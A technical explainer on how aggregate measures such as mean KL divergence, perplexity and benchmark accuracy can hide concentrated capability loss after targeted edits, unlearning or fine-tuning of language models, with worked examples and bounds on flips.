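# KL divergence and other aggregate measures as tests of capability loss after targeted model edits

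## Targeted edits and the measures used to check them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers sometimes want to correct an outdated fact in a finished model, remove material on a dangerous subject, or change its answer to one type of request. Retraining from scratch costs too much, so they adjust the existing weights. A targeted edit is an adjustment meant to alter one fact, topic or behaviour and nothing else. Collateral damage is any unintended loss of knowledge or skill caused by the edit.

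A targeted edit is meant to change its target and nothing else, but nobody can test every other prompt a user might type. Developers often use an aggregate measure instead, which is one number averaged over many tokens, prompts or questions. The usual choices are perplexity on general text, mean benchmark score and KL divergence from the original model.

### Three kinds of edit

Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) writes as

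$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i} Q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

These probabilities reflect facts the model has learned. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays sport" and "basketball". The model recalls this fact if it continues "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball".

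MEMIT, the method of that paper, rewrites such facts by changing a few chosen weight matrices. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, it changes one matrix in each of layers 3 to 8, which earlier tests had singled out as important for recalling facts about a subject. Each matrix $W$ works roughly like a lookup table. An input vector $k$, the key, encodes the subject, and the product $Wk$, the value, carries what the model retrieves about it. To turn Jordan into a baseball player, MEMIT first finds by gradient descent the internal state that would make the model answer "baseball", and derives from it a target value $m$ for each matrix. It then solves for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

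$$\sum_i \lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \cdot \operatorname{mean}_k \lVert \Delta k\rVert^2 .$$

The first part measures how badly the new facts fit. The second is the average change in the matrix's output on other inputs, weighted by $\lambda$, for which Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, call the two parts memorization and preservation. They show that ROME, an older method for editing one fact at a time, minimises the same preservation term while requiring the new fact to fit exactly.

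The preservation term is already an aggregate measure. Meng and colleagues had no access to the keys stored during pretraining, so they estimated the average from a sample of inputs. Kinds of input that are rare in the sample add little to that average, so the edit can disturb how the model handles them while barely increasing the preservation term.

Researchers who edit facts in a model check whether it gives the new answer, whether it still does so when the question is rephrased, and whether its answers about other facts stay the same. The last property is called specificity or locality. They usually test it with neighbouring prompts, which are questions close to the edited fact whose answers should not change. For example, after an edit to Michael Jordan's sport, the model should still say that Kobe Bryant played basketball.

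Unlearning aims to remove a body of knowledge rather than a single fact. The developer trains the model further using a forget set, the data whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, the data on which its behaviour should survive. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) states the aim as two conditions on the edited distribution: its KL divergence from the forget distribution must be at least $\alpha$, and its KL divergence from the preserved distribution at most $\varepsilon$. Ideally, the edited model would match one retrained without the forget set. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) uses that ideal to define "collateral forgetting" as degraded predictions on other examples that retraining would have preserved. Some knowledge outside the forget set may have depended on it and would also be lost in retraining. That loss counts as damage if the edited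 model is compared with the original, but not if it is compared with the retrained model. Large language models seldom have a retrained version, so the original has to be used for comparison.

Narrow fine-tuning changes a specific behaviour by training a model further on examples of what the developer wants, such as refusals of requests for private addresses. Gradient descent adjusts any weight where a change lowers the loss on those examples. The loss does not measure the model's behaviour on other prompts unless the developer adds a term that penalises changes there.

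### Perplexity, accuracy, KL and total variation

Take a reference text with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$. At position $t$, let $p_t$ be the original model's next-token distribution and $q_t$ the edited model's. The edited model's perplexity on the text is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\tfrac1T\sum_t \log q_t(y_t)\Big).$$

Perplexity is calculated only from the probabilities a model gives to the tokens that actually came next. A model that gave each of those tokens a probability of one fifth would have a perplexity of 5, and lower is better. *Unraveling Syntax* states the standard identity that a model's expected loss equals its KL divergence from the distribution that produced the text, plus a constant that no model can reduce. Perplexity therefore measures how close a model is to the text, without comparing it to the original model.

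Benchmark accuracy is the share of $N$ questions on which the model's answer $\hat a_i$ matches the marked answer $a_i$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\tfrac1N\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{\hat a_i=a_i\}.$$

Mean KL and total variation compare the two models directly. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, defines them, for a compressed model against its original, as

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac1T\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)},\qquad \mathrm{TV}=\tfrac1T\sum_t\tfrac12\sum_v |p_t(v)-q_t(v)|,$$

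where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit of KL is the nat. Total variation has a plainer reading: it is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others.

For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens. An edit about Michael Jordan unintentionally changes its probabilities for the prompt "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of" as follows.

| Next token | Original | Edited | Contribution to KL (nats) | Contribution to total variation |
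|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.236 | 0.10 |
| baseball | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.139 | 0.10 |
| football | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.097 | 0.20 |

A fifth of the probability has moved, and KL is just under 0.1 nats. "Basketball" is still the most probable answer, so a benchmark that scores only the top answer marks both models correct. If the shift is half as large, so that "basketball" falls only to 0.60, total variation halves to 0.10, but KL drops to 0.027, a little more than a quarter of its former value. For small changes, KL shrinks roughly with the square of the change, which is one reason a KL figure can look smaller than the shift it measures.

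Although single terms of KL can be negative, as the second row shows, their sum is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Software can still return a negative total. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, compared a small Qwen model with copies rounded to 8-bit weights. In half precision, the usual KL function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, understated the mean for one copy by 19% and returned negative values on 30% of tokens. When they rounded one layer at a time, the true divergences were between 0.000036 and 0.00026 nats, and the function returned a negative mean for 24 of the 28 layers. An edit confined to a few layers may well produce a divergence in that range. Yang and colleagues advise computing KL from the model's raw output scores, because the information is already lost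 once the probabilities are rounded.

### Which model comes first, and on what text

KL is not symmetric. In the example, putting the edited model first gives 0.109 instead of 0.097. That difference is harmless, but it grows when an edit removes nearly all of a token's probability. If the original model gives an answer a probability of 0.10, the edited model gives it 0.001, and the other tokens grow in proportion, KL is 0.37 nats with the original first and 0.10 with the edited model first. KL weights each token by its probability under the first model, so putting the original first penalizes more heavily the loss of a token to which the original gave a high probability.

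That suits a search for lost knowledge, and Felicio chooses this order to measure how far the edit disturbs the original model's own decisions. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* uses the same order because it controls the expected prediction loss of the edited distribution. However, this order is less sensitive to new errors. If the edit instead raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.10, the original-first KL is only 0.10 nats. Total variation is 0.099 in both cases.

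Both formulas also assume that the two models have read the same tokens before each prediction. Evaluators ensure this through teacher forcing, in which they feed both models the same fixed text and record what each predicts next at every position. If each model continued from its own output instead, their texts would differ from the first token on which they disagreed. One model might be partway through a sentence about basketball and the other through a sentence about baseball, so the difference between their next predictions would combine the effect of the edit with the effect of the different preceding text. For the fixed text, Felicio uses either the original model's most probable continuations or natural passages from Wikipedia.

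Teacher forcing does not show how a changed token affects the tokens after it, and a single early change can change the whole answer. It can also inflate a model's score when the score is the share of correct answer tokens. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, point out that a model given "Massachusetts" will probably predict "Institute of Technology" next, whatever the question was. On questions where the answer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, disagreed with the dataset's, the model still ranked 37.6% of the dataset's answer tokens first under teacher forcing.

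To avoid this, Liu and colleagues measure KL only at the last token of each question. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, average it over the tokens of every answer option in a multiple-choice test, and Felicio averages it over every position of a text. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026), which concerns classifiers, uses the retrained model as the reference and computes KL on the forget set, where a small value means the unlearning worked. Because all of these are called KL divergence, a figure means little unless the two models, their order and the text are also given.

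### Capability and distance

Dutta and colleagues sort such measures into two groups. Capability measures, such as accuracy and perplexity, score how well a model performs. Distance measures, such as KL divergence and total variation, score how much one model differs from another. Dutta and colleagues studied compression, which changes the whole model to make it smaller, so their numbers may not carry over to targeted edits. They argue for distance measures because a compressed model should behave as the original did. That argument also applies to an edited model, which should behave as the original did everywhere outside the edited topic.

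Capability measures can stay the same while a model changes, because gains offset losses. For example, if the original model gives each token in a two-token text a probability of 0.2, and the edited model gives one 0.4 and the other 0.1, the product is unchanged and perplexity remains 5. Dutta and colleagues note that, more generally, adding symmetric noise to a model's log-probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged. Accuracy has the same weakness. When Meng and colleagues tested specificity on randomly chosen unrelated facts, GPT-J answered 27.0% correctly before editing and 26.6% after 10,000 MEMIT edits. These averages don't show whether the model got the same questions right both times.

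Distance measures have the opposite limitation. The formula for KL doesn't include the correct answer, so KL rises whether an edit improves the model or makes it worse. Suppose the probabilities in the table were for a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan was playing in the summer of 1994, when he was on a minor-league baseball team. The edit would then have improved the model, but KL would still be 0.097 nats.

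Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express the relation between change and quality as an identity. If $V$ of $N$ answers switch between right and wrong, and a fraction $f$ of the switches are improvements, then

$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}+\frac{V(2f-1)}{N}.$$

If there are 100 switches among 1,000 questions and half are improvements, the score stays the same, but if only a tenth are improvements, it falls by eight percentage points. Across compressed copies of two models, Nikolić and colleagues found that KL tracked $V$ but was only weakly related to $f$, and that the relation to $f$ varied with the task. A large KL on text that the edit should have left alone is therefore a reason to investigate, but a different test is needed to establish whether the model lost any capability.

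Aggregate measures still have considerable advantages, chiefly that they take little computation. Nikolić and colleagues note that the public had released hundreds of compressed copies of one Qwen model, that running a full benchmark on each would be expensive, and that practitioners had turned to KL and perplexity instead. Someone editing a model also has many candidates to check, because each choice of layers and each value of $\lambda$ produces another. KL can also be approximated closely from part of the vocabulary. Felicio kept only the 64 most probable tokens at each position and grouped the rest together, and using the full vocabulary would have increased KL by a median of 0.3%.

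KL also needs no labelled answers. When Liu and colleagues checked one widely used set of specificity questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers matched the official ones on only about a third of them before any edit. On the rest, a test against the official answer cannot show whether the edit changed the model's original answer. KL compares the edited model with the original, so it can be computed on any text. It also puts different methods on one scale, provided everyone uses the same text. Liu and colleagues compare ten editing methods this way.

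A developer might edit a model, compute a mean KL of 0.01 nats over several thousand Wikipedia passages, and report that the edit left other knowledge intact. The measurement shows that the original and edited models' predictions on those passages are close on average, but the claim covers prompts in general, including those closest to the edit and those unlike any Wikipedia passage. This raises the question of what a small mean KL shows, and for which inputs.

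## Why an average can hide a large loss on a small topic

A topic's effect on mean KL depends on how many of the reference text's tokens concern it. Suppose topic $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of the tokens, and KL averages $D_k$ on them. Then

$$\overline{D}=\sum_k w_k D_k .$$

The formula also applies to averages over prompts, which *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes as the usual way to report KL for prompted models. Here $w_k$ is the topic's share of the prompts.

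### Topics with few tokens

Imagine an edit that badly damages one topic, which supplies 0.1% of the tokens. KL is 2 nats on that topic and 0.005 nats on everything else, so the mean is

$$0.001\times 2+0.999\times 0.005\approx 0.007 .$$

Two nats is a large change. An edit causes a change of about that size if it lowers the probability of the right word from 0.90 to 0.08 and the probabilities of the other words grow in proportion. Yet the mean is the same as if the edit had changed every topic by 0.007 nats, so a developer who sees only the mean can't tell which has happened.

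KL does provide one guarantee. Because no topic's KL can be negative, the damaged topic's contribution $wD_{\text{topic}}$ can't exceed the mean, and therefore

$$D_{\text{topic}}\le \frac{\overline{D}}{w}.$$

For the topic above, the upper limit is 0.007/0.001, or 7 nats, which is too high to rule out a large loss. At 7 nats, the edited model could give a probability below one in a thousand to a word the original model was certain of. The mean and the share alone can't give a tighter limit, because the topic's divergence is 7 nats if the edit changes the model's predictions only on that topic.

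| Topic's share of tokens | Largest possible topic KL if the mean is 0.01 nats | Mean KL needed to guarantee a topic KL of at most 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.00001 |

A mean of 0.0001 nats is hard to measure because it lies in the range where Yang and colleagues saw rounding errors produce negative values.

A developer who keeps the KL at every position can calculate a tighter limit. The method is to sort the positions by KL and average the highest fraction $\alpha$ of them. No topic with a share of at least $\alpha$ can have a higher average, whatever the topic is. Statisticians call this figure the conditional value at risk, and *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses it to limit a model's loss on groups that nobody has labelled. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) gives a formula which,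 with $d$ for the KL at a position, becomes

$$W_\alpha=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(d-\eta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Setting $\eta=0$ gives the simple limit, the mean divided by the share, so $W_\alpha$ is never looser than that limit. In the example, $W_\alpha$ is 2 nats if KL is the same at every position within the topic, compared with 7 for the simple limit.

In real text, the 0.1% of positions with the highest KL may come from hundreds of unrelated topics, so $W_\alpha$ can be high even when the model has not lost capability on any single topic. Estimating $W_\alpha$ also takes more data than estimating a mean. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, it takes about $1/\alpha$ times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, or about a thousand times as many for a share of 0.1%.

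### Topics missing from the sample

The guarantee requires that the topic appear in the reference text. If one document in 10,000 concerns the topic and a developer draws 1,000 documents at random, the probability of drawing none about it is

$$(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 0.90 .$$

If the sample contains no text on the topic, a low average KL doesn't limit how much the model could have lost on that topic. The measured KL would be the same even if the edit had erased everything the model knew about it.

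The developer would need about 30,000 documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one such document, and about 157,000 to have the same chance of including at least ten. Ten is a more sensible target because a single document may mention only a few of the facts that an edit could damage.

These figures hold only if the developer samples from the same kinds of text that users will send. A sample of Wikipedia passages doesn't include requests to debug a program or reply to an angry customer, and adding more passages doesn't fix that. The developer can instead collect text about each topic of concern. This can make a topic's share of the sample as large as the developer likes, but only for topics that somebody thought of.

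### One answer token among many

The first example used a KL of 2 nats at every token about the topic, which is more than the loss of a fact would normally cause. Most words in a passage follow from grammar or the words just before them, and an edited model can still predict those. If only one token in a 40-token passage depends on the lost fact, and KL is 2 nats at that token and 0.005 at the other 39, the passage averages 0.055 nats. If such passages again make up 0.1% of the reference text, the overall mean rises from 0.005 to 0.00505 nats.

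Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a related result for perplexity in models that have to copy a string of zeros and ones. If a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, confidently copies one string at every length, then at sufficiently large lengths there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same average loss. This happens because changing one bit in a very long input barely alters the model's predictions. The model therefore continues as if it had seen the first string and gets the changed bit wrong, but averaging divides the loss from that error by the length of the string.

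Veličković and colleagues tested this with a string of 0s and a copy of it ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of reproducing the final 1 fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings converged. This happened in a small Transformer trained for the task and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They note that the result depends mainly on averaging and very little on the formula for perplexity, so mean KL should have the same weakness. But the theorem concerns the errors of a single model and does not estimate how often an edit would cause them.

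There is evidence that differences between real models can be concentrated in a small part of the text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On solutions to competition math problems, the model's predictions were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions after one training method and at more than 98% after another. *Zoology* (2023) compares two types of language model trained on the same text. A single skill, recalling an association from earlier in the passage, accounted for 82% of their difference in perplexity on average, and there was no gap on other tokens.

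How concentrated the change is depends on the text and the method. Felicio measures concentration in compressed models by dividing the average of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}$, where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the KL at position $t$, by the square root of mean KL. The ratio is 1 if every token changes equally. The median was 0.75 on natural text and 0.38 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens. If some tokens changed equally and the rest not at all, these ratios would mean that 56% of tokens changed on natural text and 14% on GSM8K. *Sparse but Critical* also found much wider changes after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. Narrow fine-tuning is usually supervised, so its side effects may be less concentrated than those of reinforcement learning.

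Evaluators can avoid dilution within a passage by scoring only the tokens that matter, as Liu and colleagues do with the last token of each question. Evaluators can also check which tokens a difference comes from. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) adds up the absolute differences on the tokens that should explain a difference in perplexity between two prompts, then divides by the total difference.

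Someone still has to choose which tokens to score, and a choice that works for one purpose may not work for another. LongPPL, a variant of perplexity, scores only tokens that depend on distant context. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that LongPPL tracks models' performance on long texts but ordinary perplexity does not. On shorter reasoning texts, however, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

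### Near ties

Even when KL is measured only at the answer token, it can be small although the answer changes. Suppose the original model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the edited model gives them 0.45 and 0.55. The more likely answer changes, but KL is only 0.020 nats. If the probabilities instead go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.80 and 0.20, KL is 0.094 nats, nearly five times as large, and the more likely answer stays the same.

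The minimum KL divergence needed to reverse an answer depends on how far ahead that answer was before the edit. With two possible answers, the edit reverses the answer once it lowers the leading answer's probability below 0.50.

| Original probabilities | KL at the point of reversal (nats) | Total variation at the point of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
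| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

In every row, the total variation is half the gap between the two probabilities. Felicio proves that, for a vocabulary of any size, the top token cannot change with a smaller total variation than this. The old top token's loss in probability and the new one's gain must add up to at least the gap, and neither can exceed the total variation. The bound held at all 2.76 million positions where Felicio observed a changed token.

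The two leading tokens can also tie exactly. When models stored their output scores in a common 16-bit format, Felicio found such ties at between 0.15% and 6.21% of positions, with a median of 1.16%. At those positions, even a tiny change can decide which token comes first.

When an edit reverses a near tie between two answers, it is weak evidence of lost knowledge, since the original model barely preferred its answer. The change still matters to a user who always receives the most probable answer, and on a benchmark it counts as a full error if the original answer was right. Models are probably less certain about obscure subjects than about familiar ones. If so, an edit that shifts probabilities equally everywhere would change more answers on the obscure subjects. The number of answers that change at a given mean KL varies with the text and has to be measured.

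### Small differences over a long answer

Mean KL is a figure per token, but users read whole answers. Because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is a sum over them. Averaging that sum over answers $y$ of length $L$ written by the original model gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\big],$$

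where $P$ and $Q$ are the original and edited models' distributions over whole answers, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. This is the chain rule for KL, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) takes from Cover and Thomas's textbook on information theory. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, write it out for language models.

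A KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer, so a typical answer from the original model is about 22,000 times less probable under the edited one. The edited model's answers aren't necessarily worse, because a slight preference for different wording would have the same effect.

A small KL per token limits how much an edit can change the answer, but the limit weakens as the answer gets longer. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For a single token at 0.01 nats, the bound is 0.07, so the edit can have moved at most 7% of the probability. KL adds up over tokens, so at the same rate a 200-token answer has a KL of 2 nats, and the bound reaches 1, the largest value total variation can take. Beyond that length, the inequality doesn't rule out that the two models write entirely different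 answers.

The chain rule applies to text that the first model wrote, so a developer can't multiply the mean KL from Wikipedia passages by the length of an answer to get the KL for the whole answer. Reversing the order of the models also changes which model's text is used for the average, as Zhao and colleagues point out. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) uses this reversed form for reinforcement learning, putting the model being trained first and sampling the text from it.

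The total also doesn't show how the change is distributed. Ten nats could come from a thousand tiny shifts in wording, or from five shifts of 2 nats at points that determine the direction of the answer. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen team let the trained model write solutions but had the untrained one choose the token at positions where the two diverged most. Replacing about 5% of the tokens, or 29 per solution, reduced accuracy on a set of competition problems from 25.5% to about 8%, the untrained model's level. For a model trained with a stronger method, replacing 10% reduced accuracy from 44.8% to below 8.5%. Most of the replacement tokens looked reasonable on their own, but they led to wrong solutions. An edit that changed equally few token choices could in principle do as much harm.

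### Benchmark averages

Benchmark scores dilute losses in the same way. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects with at least 100 test questions each. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists several subjects with exactly 100, including college chemistry and computer security. If an edit reduces the score on one of these by 30 points, the model gets 30 more questions wrong. Over the 14,042 questions in the commonly used test set, the mean falls by

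$$\frac{30}{14{,}042}\approx 0.21\ \text{percentage points}.$$

Hendrycks and colleagues count 14,079 test questions, which gives the same figure. If an evaluator instead averages the 57 subject scores with equal weight, a 30-point fall in one subject lowers the average by 30/57, or 0.53 points.

A small mean KL limits the damage to any topic that the text covers, but a small change in mean benchmark accuracy doesn't, because gains elsewhere can offset a loss on one topic. Even without an exact offset, the loss could be mistaken for noise. For example, the edit might also switch 3% of the other 13,942 answers between right and wrong, with each switch equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Those 418 switches would typically raise or lower the total by about 20 questions, so a net loss of 30 would hardly stand out.

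Reporting each subject separately would reveal the 30-point fall, but a subject score is also an average. College biology has 144 questions, and if five of them concerned one narrow topic, losing all five would reduce the subject score by only 3.5 points. Errors in the test also affect the scores for small subjects more. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed, including wrong official answers in 33%, and estimated that 6.49% of questions in the whole test contain errors. A change in a virology score could partly reflect a change in how often the model agrees with wrong official answers.

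In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subgroups inside a labelled class, and warned that larger subgroups can dominate the overall score. One of their examples was a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest x-rays. It scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on the 80% of pneumothorax cases in the test set that had a drain and 0.77 on the rest, so it did worse on untreated patients, who were in the most danger.

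A hip-fracture model had the same weakness on a smaller scale. It detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of 643 cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also grouped images automatically by the classifier's internal features. On the chest x-rays, 84% of the images in the group with few errors had drains, compared with 17% in the group with many errors. The method separated the subgroups poorly on a set of bone and joint x-rays.

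In medical imaging, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the patient and scan data that developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that splitting results by recorded categories can't reveal a failure caused by something nobody recorded. Likewise, a developer who scores an edited language model separately on each of the 57 MMLU subjects may still miss a loss on a narrow topic within one subject or on a topic that none of them covers.

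### When a small mean is good evidence

These calculations show that an average can hide a loss, but not that targeted edits cause such losses. An edit's side effects might be spread evenly, in which case the mean would describe every topic fairly well. An even spread seems more likely for compression than for an edit designed to affect one topic, but only measuring topics separately can show whether the effects are even.

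KL detects missing knowledge well when the test text depends on that knowledge. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) compares a model that has memorised copyrighted passages with one that has never learned them. It has the first model continue a passage for 50 tokens and computes KL(first ‖ second) at each step. KL was consistently large on memorised passages, because the first model gave high probability to a continuation that the second model considered unlikely. Very high values were much rarer on creative and factual prompts. An edit that erased a memorised passage would produce the same kind of gap between the original and edited models, and a reference text containing the passage would reveal it.

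Good coverage also makes the guarantee useful. Suppose a developer worried about virology makes half of the reference questions about it and measures KL only at the answer token. If the mean is 0.001 nats, KL on the virology questions averages at most 0.002 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality total variation on them averages at most 0.032. An answer that led the next most likely answer by 0.5 in probability can change only if total variation at that position is at least 0.25. At most 13% of the virology answers can have moved that far. The real share would probably be much lower, because reaching 13% would require the edit to move exactly those answers by just enough and leave all the others unchanged.

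That is strong evidence about virology as a whole, at least for questions like those in the reference set, but weaker evidence about narrower topics within virology. If questions on coronaviruses make up 2% of the reference set, their KL could average up to 0.05 nats. If questions on a single strain make up one in 10,000, the limit is again 10 nats.

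## How many answers change at a given divergence

Mean KL measures how far a model's probabilities have moved, but users notice whether its answers have changed. In most experiments that relate the two, researchers altered a whole model by compressing it or training it further. They then ran the original and altered models on the same questions or text and counted flips, which are answers or token choices that differ between the models.

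### Flips behind a steady score

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) asked which examples a network forgets when it is compressed. Comparing average accuracy can't answer that. As Felicio notes, in 2021 Xu and colleagues defined a flip rate for compressed copies of BERT, an early language model, and called it label loyalty.

Dutta and colleagues applied the idea to large language models in 2024. They counted a flip when an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but not when it changed from one wrong answer to another. They tested six methods of quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original model's, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one method, which kept the weights at 8 bits, caused a negligible number of flips. When they instead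 removed layers from the end of Llama 2 13B, MMLU accuracy hardly changed at first, but flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed.

More answers flipped on harder tasks. One 4-bit method flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, which asks easier questions about everyday physical situations. Two methods flipped 12–30% of answers on GSM8K, where the model must write out a multi-step solution.

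Gains can offset losses even though a right answer can become wrong in several ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options, which is smaller when the model is wrong and makes those answers easier to change. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B had an average gap of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. After 4-bit quantization, 5.0% of its right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

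Suppose the model had answered 60% of the questions correctly. Then 3.0% of all answers would go from right to wrong, and 5.3% would change from a wrong answer to another option. If a third of those new answers were right, as expected by chance with three options left, the gains would be 1.8% and accuracy would fall by about 1.2 points. For the gains to match the losses, 57% would have to be right. Dutta and colleagues say the share is usually above a third because the remaining options aren't equally likely. A share of 57% is plausible if the right answer is often the model's second choice.

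This balance depends on the edit disturbing right and wrong answers alike. If an edit erases what a model knows about one topic, there is no reason to expect gains on that topic to offset the losses.

Flips also appear to matter outside multiple-choice tests. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the compressed models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and models with more flips tended to get lower grades.

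The absence of flips is weaker evidence. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, compressed five models to as few as 2 bits per weight. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the two smallest models had 62.2% accuracy and no flips at every level of compression, because they answered "true" to every question. A developer who counts flips therefore has to use questions that the original model can answer, because otherwise there is no capability to lose.

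### From KL to changed tokens

On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL and flips, where 1 would mean that both rank the compressed models identically. A rank correlation doesn't show how many flips to expect at a KL of, say, 0.01 nats. Felicio's single-author preprint from October 2026 measures that directly.

Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included rounding the weights, pruning (setting some weights to zero), removing layers and adding random noise. Felicio then ran each copy and its original on the same text and recorded the share of positions at which the most probable token differed. This flip rate includes every changed token, whether or not the change made the text worse, so it isn't comparable with the flips of Dutta and colleagues, which are answers that changed between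 right and wrong.

The flip rate was close to total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of copies between 0.89 and 1.29. If total variation is 0.02, about 2% of token choices change.

KL needs a conversion. A small alteration shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in direct proportion to its size, and the number of flips grows in step. Since KL grows roughly with the square of a small change, as noted earlier, flips grow roughly with the square root of KL:

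$$\text{flip rate}\approx\kappa\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

KL therefore falls by a larger factor than the number of changed token choices, or flips. Felicio compared ordinary 4-bit rounding with Gemma models that Google had trained to tolerate it. The training reduced KL to between 0.29 and 0.57 of its value under ordinary rounding, but reduced flips only to between 0.55 and 0.77. A developer has to reduce KL to about a quarter of its value to halve the number of flips.

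The square-root relation held up to about 0.25 nats, above which flips grew faster. For a given model and text, all nine kinds of alteration followed nearly the same curve. But the factor $\kappa$ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across 54 combinations of model and text. At a mean KL of 0.01 nats, this means that between 1.3% and 5.7% of token choices change, so the same KL can correspond to about a fourfold difference in how many choices change.

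### The Jensen factor

Most of that variation comes from how KL is averaged. Felicio splits the conversion into three ratios:

$$\frac{\text{flip rate}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}}=\frac{\text{flip rate}}{\mathrm{TV}}\times c\times J,$$

$$c=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_t \mathrm{TV}_t}{\operatorname{mean}_t\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}},\qquad J=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_t\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_t\mathrm{KL}_t}} .$$

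The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is true by definition. Felicio's contribution is to measure each ratio. Flips per unit of total variation stayed near 1, and $c$ stayed between 0.44 and 0.51. Only $J$ varied widely, from 0.31 to 0.82, and it accounted for 70% of the variance in the conversion (on a log scale). Felicio calls $J$ the Jensen factor, after Jensen's inequality, which implies that an average of square roots can't exceed the square root of the average.

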